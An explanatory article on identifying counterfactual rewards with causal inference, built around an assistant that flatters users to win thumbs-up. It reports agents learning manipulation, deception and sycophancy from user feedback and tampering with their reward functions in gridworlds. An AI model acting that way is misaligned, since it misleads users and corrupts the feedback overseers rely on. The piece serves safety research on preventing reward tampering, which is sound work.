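# Identifying counterfactual rewards from interaction data: what an agent would have earned had its reward process been left untouched

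## What is a counterfactual reward, and what does it mean to identify one?

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. The *reward process* is everything that determines this reward: the people or programs that score the agent's behaviour (its *evaluators*), their feedback, any reward function that engineers train on that feedback, and later updates to that function. An agent that can affect this process can raise its reward without doing its task better. Several proposals would therefore score the agent by a *counterfactual reward*, which is the reward its behaviour would receive if the reward process were as it would have been under some reference behaviour, the *default policy*. Once the agent has departed from the default policy, researchers cannot observe this reward directly and have to infer it from records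 and experiments. Whether they can is a question for causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions.

### An assistant and its evaluator

Suppose a user describes a business plan to a chat assistant and asks whether the plan is good. The assistant chooses an action, A. It can assess the plan plainly (A = 0), which is the default action, or praise the user's judgement first and then assess the plan (A = 1). The action affects the state of the conversation, S, which is 1 if the assessment is sound and 0 if it is not. It also affects the user, who is the evaluator. The user's attitude, Z, is 1 if the user is well disposed towards the assistant when scoring it and 0 if the user is neutral. The user then gives the reward, R, which is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 otherwise.

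An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that praise takes the place of some analysis, so that 70% of assessments without praise are sound but only 50% of those with praise are. Suppose also that 20% of users are well disposed whatever the assistant does, 60% become so only if it praises them, and 20% stay neutral either way. Which group a user falls into has no bearing on whether the assessment is sound. Well-disposed users approve of any assessment, while neutral users approve only of sound ones.

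Praise then earns a thumbs up in 90% of conversations, from the 80% of users who are well disposed and half of the other 20%. Plain assessment earns one in 76%. An agent that learns from thumbs up will learn to praise, and its assessments will get worse. To find the counterfactual reward for praise, we hold each user in the condition a plain assessment would have left them in. Only 20% are then well disposed, and half of the remaining 80% see a sound assessment, so praise earns a thumbs up in 60% of conversations, less than the 76% for plain assessment. Praise gains 30 points by influencing users and loses 16 through worse work, but the thumbs up data show only the net gain of 14.

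The pattern also occurs outside invented cases. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user approval and found that the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. A milder version appears in ordinary preference data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of training data collected by the AI company Anthropic, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

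Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself. This excludes "gaming", where the agent finds an unintended behaviour that an intact reward process scores well. To judge whether influence on a reward function is inappropriate, they use a set of conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward to match the intended task. The agent tampers when its influence makes one of those conditions fail. In their toy world, an agent that is supposed to gather diamonds can step on tiles that switch the reward for diamonds and for rocks between −1 and +1. The agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

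Praise that makes a user less critical plausibly breaks such a condition, since the designers wanted a clear-headed verdict on the assessment. A patient explanation of cash flow also changes the user, but few people would call that tampering. Unlike the definition of tampering, the counterfactual reward doesn't separate these cases, because it removes every effect on the evaluator relative to the default, welcome or not. It also differs from the reward the designers intended. In the example, praise has a counterfactual reward of 60% although only 50% of its assessments are sound, because some users approve of bad assessments even without being praised.

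### The case as a causal model

The 60% came from knowing how the example works inside. A *structural causal model* writes such knowledge down. In the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts: background variables that factors outside the model determine, the variables of interest, a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables, and a probability distribution over the background. For the assistant the functions are:

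- A = f_A(U_A)
- S = f_S(A, U_S)
- Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)
- R = f_R(S, Z)

U_Z is the type of user, U_S is whatever else determines whether an assessment is sound, and U_A is whatever determines whether the assistant gives praise. The last function returns 1 if S or Z is 1. In general, R would have its own background variable, but this example doesn't need one.

A *causal graph* shows which variables may directly affect which others, without the formulas: A → S, A → Z, S → R, Z → R. A double-headed arrow joins two variables that may share a background cause, called a *confounder*. An arrow from A to Z allows for an effect without requiring one. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules an effect out, so leaving out the arrow from A to R means assuming that the action affects the reward only through S and Z.

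An experimenter who makes the assistant praise everybody replaces f_A with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions and the background unchanged. This replacement is the *do-operator*, written do(A = 1). The *potential outcome* R(1) is the reward that a given conversation would yield in the altered model, and R(0) is the reward it would yield under plain assessment. Every conversation has both. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that the data connect to these quantities through an assumption of consistency: if the assistant praised the user, the observed reward equals R(1). R(0) is then not observed for that conversation.

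Replacing one function is valid only if the others stay the same. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail when a treatment changes how the outcome is measured, for instance by changing how patients report it. Reward tampering is a problem of this kind. The model therefore represents the evaluator's condition as a separate variable, Z, so that f_R can stay fixed while Z changes. If praise changed the scoring in a way that Z doesn't capture, the model would be wrong, and so would any counterfactual reward computed from it.

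With Z in place, the counterfactual reward of praise is R(1, Z(0)): the reward under praise, with the evaluator's condition at the value it would have taken under plain assessment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this form, an outcome under one action with an intermediate variable at its value under another, as a *nested counterfactual*. Write R(1, z) for the reward under praise when something fixes the user's condition at z. Then

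P(R(1, Z(0)) = 1) = P(R(1, 1) = 1, Z(0) = 1) + P(R(1, 0) = 1, Z(0) = 0) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

Each term on the right combines what would happen under praise with what would happen under plain assessment in the same conversation, and we can never observe both.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers, now known as Pearl's hierarchy. Each layer includes a different question about the assistant's reward.

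The first layer concerns what an observer sees, such as the share of logged conversations ending in a thumbs up among those in which the assistant praised the user, P(R = 1 | A = 1). The second concerns the result of an intervention, such as the share that would end in a thumbs up if the assistant praised everyone, P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)). The third concerns what would have happened in the same case. For example, suppose the assistant praised a user and got a thumbs up. A third-layer question is whether it would still have got one if the user had been in the condition that a plain assessment would have produced.

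These questions have different answers in the example. Suppose the logs come from an earlier version of the assistant that could tell from the tone of a message which users would stay neutral whatever it did. It assessed those users' plans plainly and praised everyone else. In its logs, 100% of the praised users approve, and 70% of the others do. Under intervention the figures are 90% and 76%, as before. The third question can be answered for conversations in which the assistant praised at random and received approval. Two thirds of them (0.6 divided by 0.9) would still have received a thumbs up with the user in the default condition, and the remaining third received one only because the user changed.

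Ranking two actions by their average reward in the logs can even put the worse one first. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, while the learning agent cannot see age. For one setting of the model, the logged recovery rate is 0% for the first treatment and 25% for the second. If the agent assigned the treatments itself, the rates would be 40% and 20%. The order reverses because the physicians gave the better treatment only to the oldest patients, whom neither treatment could help.

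The step from the second layer, interventions, to the third, counterfactuals, is less familiar. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which somebody offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Guessing heads and guessing tails are equally good policies, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. You can't observe that outcome by playing again, because each game uses a new flip. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the same point about medicine, where nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

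The average counterfactual reward, the 60%, belongs to the third layer because it combines two actions within one case. It could be mistaken for an ordinary experimental quantity because it is not conditioned on any particular thumbs up. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe distributions that span several "parallel worlds".

Bareinboim and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one layer of the causal hierarchy leave some questions at the layer above undetermined. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) added that no assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general can be verified statistically. Anyone who reports a counterfactual reward should therefore list the assumptions behind it, though neither theorem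 rules out identifying a particular counterfactual in a particular graph.

### Identification and estimation

A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the assumptions and the available data distributions. The definition in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) suits interaction data well because it allows any available mix of observational and experimental distributions. It requires that these distributions, together with a causal graph, determine a unique value for the counterfactual. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes algorithms that search the models that fit for the largest and smallest values of the quantity, then check whether the two agree.

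So two models that fit the same data but give different answers are enough to refute identifiability. A rival to the model of the assistant does not divide users into types. In the rival, the earlier assistant praised a random 80% of users, every user it praised became well disposed, and no other user did. Soundness works as before. The resulting logs have exactly the same joint distribution of A, S, Z and R as the logs of the original model.

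| Quantity | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the logs after praise | 100% | 100% |
| Approval in the logs after plain assessment | 70% | 70% |
| Approval if the assistant praises everyone | 90% | 100% |
| Approval if it praises no one | 76% | 70% |
| Counterfactual reward of praise | 60% | 50% |

An analyst cannot tell which column is true from a million logged conversations, or even a billion. Sampling error, by contrast, shrinks with more data. In a randomised trial with 1,000 praised conversations, an approval rate of 90% has a standard error of just under one percentage point, and with 100,000 conversations the error falls to about a tenth of a point. The ten-point gap between the columns stays the same however long the log grows. *Estimation* means getting close to a quantity that the data distributions fix, and it comes after identification. Pearl (2022) remarks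 that once somebody has derived a formula for the target in terms of those distributions, the remaining step is no longer causal and standard statistical methods can carry it out.

Adding assumptions can make a quantity identifiable. Suppose the analyst assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the earlier assistant's choice to praise and the user's disposition. This removes the double-headed arrow between A and Z from the graph and rules out the original model. The analyst can then estimate the effect of praising everyone directly from the logs, as 100%. If the world works like the original model, that figure is wrong, even though it is precise and identified under the assumption. Identifiability depends on the question, the assumptions and the data, and it is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

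Randomising the action would distinguish these two models, since one predicts 90% approval after praise and the other 100%, but it does not in general identify the counterfactual reward.

### What counts as interaction data

*Logs* record what happened under an existing policy. At best they supply the joint distribution of A, S, Z and R under that policy, which reflects any hidden factors that influenced its choices. *Randomised actions* supply the distribution of S, Z and R under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1), because the actions are chosen independently of those factors. *Feedback records* hold the scores and whatever the operator knows about who gave them, when, and what the evaluator had already seen of the agent.

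The example makes all these sources look more useful than they are, because it treats Z as a recorded variable. In practice, the operator sees a thumbs up but not the user's disposition. The operator may have proxies, such as the warmth of the user's messages or the user's scores for other assistants, but a proxy for Z may miss some influence. A reward function stored as a computer file is easier to inspect, since the operator can keep a copy of each version.

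The potential outcomes above assume that the action in one conversation has no effect on the reward in another, which statisticians call no interference. This assumption fails if the same user returns after a week of praise, or if the operator trains a shared reward function on everyone's feedback, so that flattering one user changes later scores for others. The analyst must then treat the user's whole history, or the whole training run, as one case, so a million conversations that feed one reward function may amount to a single case.

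## Which untouched reward do the published proposals ask for?

Praise scored 60% in the example because each user kept the attitude that a plain assessment would have left them with, but there are other ways to leave a reward process untouched. Some published proposals freeze the process as it stands now, and others let it develop as it would have without the agent's influence. These approaches can give opposite answers, as in the gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, where an agent can switch the rewards for diamonds and rocks. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent walks over a tile where a user corrects it. The agent should therefore gather rocks according to the initial function, but diamonds according to the function the user would have put in place.

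### Scoring by today's function

In *current reward function optimisation*, the agent at time k predicts the states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function frozen as it is at time k. Everitt and colleagues write the reward for the state at a later time t as R(S_t; Θ_k), where Θ_k is the function's parameters at time k. An ordinary agent uses R(S_t; Θ_t) instead, so it can gain by changing Θ_t.

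For the chat assistant, Θ_k corresponds to the user's attitude just before the reply. The example has not yet specified this attitude, so suppose that 40% of users arrive well disposed. Half of them remain well disposed whatever the assistant does. The other half are among the 60% of users who end up well disposed only if the assistant praises them. If users scored the reply with the attitude they arrived with, praise would earn a thumbs up from the 40% and from half of the rest, or 70% in total. A plain assessment would earn 82%. Both figures are higher than the previous section's 60% and 76% because they include goodwill that a plain assessment would have removed.

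This is the easiest of the untouched rewards to compute. Θ_k is set before the agent acts, so it is the same whichever action follows, and the operator doesn't have to combine two incompatible histories. If the reward function is a computer file, the operator can keep a copy and run it on whatever states an experiment produces. A human evaluator can't be copied this way, so the operator has to predict how the user, in their mood before the agent acted, would score an assessment that did not yet exist.

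The current reward function also changes over time. At the next step the agent uses Θ_{k+1}, so if praise makes a user warmer in the first turn, that warmer user sets the standard for the second. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. The first foresees that its later actions will serve a different reward function, so it protects the current one. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The second plans as if the current function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent ends up gathering diamonds.

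Permanently freezing the evaluator has a different drawback. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call the frozen evaluator the *initial reward* and warn of lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Under the initial reward, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them.

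### Scoring by the function that would have developed

The *counterfactual reward function* avoids the lock-in by letting the reward process continue in a hypothetical history. Everitt and colleagues fix a safe policy that exerts as little influence as possible, and write Θ̃_t for the reward function that would have been in force at time t if that policy had chosen every action. The agent's reward is R(S_t; Θ̃_t), which applies this function to the state the agent actually brings about.

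They draw this as a *twin network*, which contains the causal graph twice. For the assistant, one copy holds the real action, the real assessment S and the user's real attitude Z. The other holds a plain assessment and the attitude Z̃ that follows from it. The copies share their background variables because the user and business plan are the same in both. The reward takes S from the real copy and Z̃ from the other. No arrow leads from the real action to Z̃, so praise can't improve the standard of judgement, and can only provide evidence about Z̃ through the shared background variables.

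In the gridworld, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would reward diamonds under this policy, so it gathers diamonds. The safe policy leads to the same reward function every time, so one run would be enough to identify it. The assistant's users vary more. Some would be well disposed after a plain assessment but most would not, so an analyst also has to know which attitude goes with which assessment. In this one-turn case, the counterfactual reward function is the nested counterfactual R(1, Z(0)) from the previous section, which averages 60%.

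Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a more general version in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it, and call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does. Suppose somebody tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write a reward function itself and put it in the envelope. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note is useless, because the note carries no information about what would have been there.

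Any learning process can be converted in this way. Let μ be an environment, π a default policy, h a complete history of actions and observations, and f a reward function. The original process assigns a probability P(f | h) to each function after each history. The converted process uses

P(f | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(f | h).

The agent adopts the reward functions it would have learned from the histories that the default policy would produce in environment μ. The agent doesn't know μ and has to infer it from what it observes, but its actions cannot change P(f | μ). For the assistant, μ includes the type of user. A user who can be won over only by praise counts as neutral, even after the assistant has won them over.

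An agent can manipulate its reward even if it leaves the *average* reward function unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides which colour it plays, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is still one half, so the average reward function is the same. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

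The same distinction separates the counterfactual reward function from a close relative, which Carroll and colleagues call the *natural shifts reward*. It scores each state by a weighted average over the evaluator's possible conditions, with weights equal to their probabilities under a policy of inaction. With plain assessment as the default, the formula for praise is the average of

P(Z(0) = 1) f_R(S(1), 1) + P(Z(0) = 0) f_R(S(1), 0),

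where S(1) is the soundness of the assessment under praise. This comes to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, the same as before, but only because the type of user has no bearing on soundness. Suppose instead that the 20% of users who are well disposed anyway all receive sound assessments. Their goodwill then adds no approval that soundness wouldn't have earned, and the counterfactual reward of praise falls to 50%. If they all receive unsound ones, it rises to 70%. The natural shifts reward stays at 60% throughout, because it never asks which user received which assessment.

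### Removing every effect that runs through the evaluator

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start by dividing the world into robust state and *delicate* state, rather than from reward functions. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. The *path-specific objective* is the agent's return with the delicate state held at the value it would have taken under a default action. If the delicate state is the user's attitude, the objective is again R(1, Z(0)).

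Strictly, they define the objective as an effect, the difference between this return and the return under the default action. For praise that is 60% − 76% = −16 points, the same loss through worse work as in the previous section. The return under the default is the same for every action the agent considers, so leaving it out does not change how the actions rank.

The path-specific objective and the counterfactual reward function can give different results when the evaluator's condition affects later states. Suppose the conversation has a second turn, and well-disposed users share their accounts with the assistant while neutral users don't. The assistant's follow-up assessments are sound 80% of the time with the accounts and 50% without them. Now consider a user who becomes well-disposed, and so shares the accounts, only if praised. If the assistant praises this user, the counterfactual reward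 function gives 80% approval, because a neutral user scores an assessment made with the accounts. The path-specific objective gives 50%, because it treats the user as neutral throughout, so the assistant never gets the accounts. The counterfactual reward function therefore still includes part of what praise gains by influencing the user. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward function is "private" to the agent, with no direct effect on the state. This assumption is reasonable when the reward function is a file on a server, but not when it is a person who takes part in the conversation.

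Both quantities belong to the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy, though experiments can identify some quantities in that layer. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) considers decision problems in which the experimenter feeds a system a physician's response under one action and an AI's response under another, then observes the reward for the same unit. Farquhar and colleagues report that experiments do not identify the path-specific objective beyond effects of a single time-step.

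### Asking about one logged conversation

The quantities so far are averages that could guide what an agent does next. An auditor reading old logs, perhaps to correct the feedback before anyone trains on it, needs an answer for each record. The previous section put the chance that a thumbs up after praise would have survived at two thirds, but a record that also shows whether the assessment was sound allows a sharper answer. For a conversation with praise, an unsound assessment and a thumbs up, the quantity is

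P(R(1, Z(0)) = 1 | A = 1, S = 0, Z = 1, R = 1).

Bareinboim and colleagues interpret a counterfactual as a statement about what Y would be "in situation U = u" had X been different. The background U stays as it was in the logged conversation, and since nobody observed it, the auditor has to infer it. The post *counterfactuals on pomdp* describes how to do this for an agent that sees only part of its environment. The method uses the actual history to infer the probability of each hidden state at the point where the actual and counterfactual histories diverge. It then computes what would have followed from each state and averages the results, weighting by those probabilities.

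In the example, the hidden state is the user's type. A user who approved of an unsound assessment after praise must be among the 20% who are always well disposed or the 60% who are well disposed only after praise. The chance that this user would have approved without the praise is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 25%. If the assessment was sound, the chance is 100%.

The average depends on how attitudes after a plain assessment are related to the soundness of praised ones. The 25% for the logged conversation also depends on how one user's reactions to praise and to plain assessment are related. Suppose instead that 16% of users are well disposed either way, 64% only after praise, 4% only after a plain assessment because praise irritates them, and 16% never. Praise still leaves 80% of users well disposed and plain assessment 20%. If type again has no bearing on soundness, the average counterfactual reward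 of praise is still 60%, but the chance for the logged conversation falls from 25% to 0.16/0.8 = 20%.

Fixed types can describe users who behave randomly, because a type can specify in advance how each chance event in a user's behavior turns out. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that for any finite number of turns, a partially observed environment has a deterministic equivalent with all its uncertainty in the initial state, and that no sequence of actions and observations would let an agent tell the two apart.

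### None of these is the intended reward

If the assistant's designers want only sound assessments, the intended reward is 50% for praise and 70% for plain assessment. Someone who knew the counterfactual reward perfectly still could not derive these figures from it.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that aim directly at the intended reward function, Θ_*, which they treat as a hidden quantity that user feedback gives evidence about. Such an agent needs a prior distribution over Θ_* and a likelihood, which is a rule for how probable each piece of feedback is under each candidate for Θ_*. Because neither Θ_* nor the rewards it implies ever appear in the data, the agent can't learn the likelihood, and the designer has to supply it. For example, one likelihood attributes the thumbs up for an unsound assessment after praise to goodwill towards the assistant, while another treats it as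 a correct score from a user who wanted encouragement and got it, and the logs are consistent with both. Designers commonly assume that users are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to approve a result the better it serves their goal, but feedback that an agent has corrupted need not follow that pattern.

The counterfactual reward function is meant to avoid this difficulty. Everitt and colleagues give a demanding condition under which an agent can learn to estimate it: the reward function results from "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" that work the same way in the real history and under the safe policy.

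As before, stability depends on whether the model has a variable for everything about the evaluator that the agent can change. For example, months of flattery may make a user less attentive, and Z does not record that change.

An agent can learn the mechanism only if the mechanism has operated somewhere under conditions like those of the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agent has explored the gridworld and seen how the user makes corrections. An assistant that has praised every user has no record of how anyone scores after a plain assessment. Even with such records, it could learn only how often each outcome follows each action. In the audit example, the two populations of users have equally stable mechanisms and produce the same frequencies under both actions, but the untouched reward for the logged conversation differs between them.

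The pseudo-code in the same paper also brings back some of what the argument was meant to remove, because its algorithm for the counterfactual reward function takes a prior over Θ_* and a model of how the updates depend on it. The algorithm infers Θ_* by Bayes' rule, then simulates the safe policy. It uses Θ_* because Θ_* is a common cause of the updates in the actual and counterfactual histories, so what the user did is evidence about what the user would have done.

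This approach still has an advantage over aiming at the intended reward, though a smaller one than it first seems. Here the hidden variable only has to predict the user's behaviour, so any label that sorts users by how they react would work as well as their true goals. An operator can test some of those predictions by running the safe policy with other users, but no run of any policy would show whether an estimate of Θ_* matches what the designers had in mind.

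Everitt and colleagues point out that, because the counterfactual reward ignores the real history, the agent may disregard a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose a careless answer about cash flow prompts a user to say that they want risks listed first. Under the safe policy, the agent would not have given the careless answer and the user would not have made the request, so the counterfactual reward function leaves it out.

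### The choice of default

Every quantity defined relative to a default changes when the default does. If the default leaves a share p of users well disposed, the counterfactual reward is p + 0.5(1 − p) for praise and p + 0.7(1 − p) for plain assessment. A curt default that leaves nobody well disposed gives 50% and 70%. If the operator's default is the last deployed assistant, which praised everyone, the figures are 90% and 94%. Plain assessment still earns more, but the penalty for praise shrinks from 20 points to 4 because most of the influence is now part of the default.

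In other cases the ranking reverses. Armstrong and colleagues tested a gridworld agent that learns from its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money is worth 10 if "banker" is the right answer, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if "doctor" is, and every step costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, which makes her answer the right one by definition. If she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", going straight for the money earns 9.9. Had the default been to walk to the father, the same behaviour would have earned −0.1. In another version, the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either. An ordinary agent asks the father, who is nearer, and expects 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, it averages only 2.45, while the agent with the counterfactual objective asks her and averages 5.0. Nothing in the gridworld favours one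 parent's answer over the other's, and with the father as default, the ordinary agent's true average would have been 5.2.

A good default policy can be a poor way to do the task. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to people wearing them. If it maximises its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. They propose rewarding drink sales according to whether the customer *would have* a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards. Always checking is a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1, but it reveals exactly who is an adult. They add that the method does not help when people want the event to give them control over the agent in the actual world.

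Saying nothing may not be a neutral default for the assistant. A user who has never seen an assessment may have no settled view by which to score one, and switching the assistant off could send them to a more flattering competitor. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence in settings where it is hardest to define.

The designer must also choose when the default policy begins. The counterfactual reward function follows the safe policy from the start of the history. Farquhar and colleagues instead restart the default from the current state at each decision, so if an assistant accidentally flatters a user in the first turn, the user's resulting warmth is part of the starting state for the second. Their agent still has no incentive to flatter on purpose, but over a long conversation its scores may drift from those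 an unflattered user would give.

The table gives each quantity for praise, with plain assessment as the default, and Z_k is the user's attitude on arrival. The formulas are for a single turn, and the percentages are averages except in the row for one logged conversation. Computing any row except the last also requires knowing how users in each relevant condition score sound and unsound assessments.

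| Quantity | Formula | Example | Layer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | f_R(S(1), Z_k) | 70% | Second | A copy of today's function, or the user's attitude on arrival; the action's effect on the state |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_z P(Z(0) = z) f_R(S(1), z) | 60% | Second | Separate experiments with the action and the default, with the evaluator's condition recorded |
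| Counterfactual reward function | f_R(S(1), Z(0)) | 60% | Third | The same, plus how S(1) and Z(0) go together in one case |
| Path-specific objective | R(1, Z(0)) | 60% | Third | The same, plus any effect of the evaluator's condition on later states |
| One logged conversation | Probability that R(1, Z(0)) = 1, given A = 1, S = 0, Z = 1, R = 1 | 25% | Third | The log, plus how one user's reactions to both actions go together |
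| Intended reward | R(S(1); Θ_*) | 50% | None, until the designer links Θ_* to feedback | A prior and a likelihood from the designer; feedback; the action's effect on the state |

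## When do experiments on the agent's actions settle the answer?

Whether experiments can reveal the counterfactual reward of praise depends on how the soundness of the assessment after praise, S(1), is related to the attitude the user would have had after a plain assessment, Z(0), in the same conversation. An operator can't observe both in the same conversation, but if they are unrelated, the operator can measure each in a separate experiment and combine the results.

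### One step without confounding

Write a for the action to be scored and ā for the default action. The derivation begins by sorting cases according to the condition z that the evaluator would have been in under the default:

E[R(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_z E[R(a, z) | Z(ā) = z] P(Z(ā) = z).

This step needs no assumptions beyond the causal model itself, and *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* proves that the same move removes the nesting from any nested counterfactual. The next step is the one that can fail. Suppose that R(a, z), the reward when an experimenter fixes both the action and the evaluator's condition, is independent of Z(ā). Then the condition "given Z(ā) = z" makes no difference, and both remaining factors describe ordinary experiments:

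E[R(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_z E[R | do(a, z)] P(z | do(ā)).

With the original example's figures, the formula gives 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%, as before.

Nobody can set a user's attitude by hand, as the experiment do(a, z) requires, but randomising the action is enough if no hidden factor affects both the attitude and anything else that determines the reward. Among 1,000 praised users, about 200 stay neutral and 100 of those approve, which gives the approval rate of 0.5. Among 1,000 users who get a plain assessment, about 200 are well disposed, which gives the proportion of 0.2. The trial must include some praised users who stay neutral, a requirement statisticians call overlap, because if praise won everybody over, there would be no data on how neutral users score an assessment that praises them.

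A different calculation avoids recording attitudes altogether. In the assistant's graph, the action affects the reward only through soundness and attitude. So the operator can look at how users score sound and unsound assessments after the plain treatment, and weight those scores by how often praised assessments are sound:

E[R(1, Z(0))] = Σ_s E[R | do(A = 0), S = s] P(S = s | do(A = 1)).

When assessments are plain, users approve of all the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Half of praised assessments are sound, so the result is again 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. This version requires somebody to check whether the assessments are sound, which is often easier than finding out the user's mood. It also works when praise makes every user approve, as long as some plain assessments are sound and some are not.

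Both calculations depend on S(1) being independent of Z(0). This is a *cross-world assumption*, meaning it concerns outcomes under incompatible actions in the same case. It follows from the graph if the background variables U_S and U_Z are independent, because S(1) and Z(0) then share no source of randomness. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen associate formulas that send different values along different arrows with Pearl's model, in which all background variables are independent. A weaker model by the statistician James Robins supports a smaller class of formulas.

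A trial can produce the same results as it would under independence even when independence fails. Suppose that users who are always well disposed always receive a sound assessment after praise, perhaps because they document their plans well. Users who become well disposed only after praise receive one a third of the time, and users who are always neutral receive one half of the time. After a plain assessment, 70% of each group get a sound one, as before. In the praised arm, half of the well-disposed users have sound assessments (0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4, out of 0.8), and so do half of the neutral ones. Attitude and soundness are therefore uncorrelated in both arms, and every figure matches the original example. But the counterfactual reward of praise is now 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 50%, while both formulas still give 60%.

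### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The formulas can also fail without a hidden common cause if the evaluator reacts to the agent's work. An example adapted from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) changes only what directly affects the user's attitude, replacing praise with the soundness of the assessment. The user is well disposed exactly when the assessment is sound, so Z copies S. The user gives a thumbs up if S = 1 or Z = 1, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Soundness depends on the action and on a noise variable u, which takes three equally likely values. The table lists two models of that dependence, with soundness after a plain assessment first and after praise second.

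| Value of u | Model 1: S(0), S(1) | Model 2: S(0), S(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, two thirds of plain assessments and one third of praised ones are sound. The models differ only in how they pair plain results with praised results, and an experiment produces only one of the two results for each conversation, so experiments on the action can't separate the models. Experiments that also fix S or Z can't either, because everything after S works identically in both models.

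| Mean reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assessment, do(A = 0) | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Praise, do(A = 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Praise, with the user made neutral, do(A = 1, Z = 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Praise, with the user made well disposed, do(A = 1, Z = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Praise, with the user as after a plain assessment, R(1, Z(0)) | 1 | 5/6 |

For the last row, the user is certain to approve if the assessment would have been sound after at least one of the two actions. A sound praised assessment earns approval directly, and a sound plain one would have left the user well disposed. In model 1 this condition holds for every value of u, so the mean is 1. In model 2 it fails only at u = 3, where the user tosses the coin, so the mean is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

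Plain assessment earns 5/6 in both models, so an agent trained to maximise the counterfactual reward would praise users in model 1 and be indifferent between praise and plain assessment in model 2. The one-step formula still gives 1 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 8/9, which is wrong in both models.

### The recanting witness

S causes the problem because it has to take its value under praise along the path to the reward through the user's verdict on the work, but its value under plain assessment along the path through the user's attitude. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story.

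To state their criterion, take the causal graph and cut every arrow along which the default action should operate, leaving the others open. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if all of the following exist:

- an open path from the action to W
- an open path from W to the reward
- another path from W to the reward that contains a cut arrow.

Experiments identify the effect if there is no recanting witness and the background variables are independent. If there is a recanting witness, even the full set of possible experiments does not identify it.

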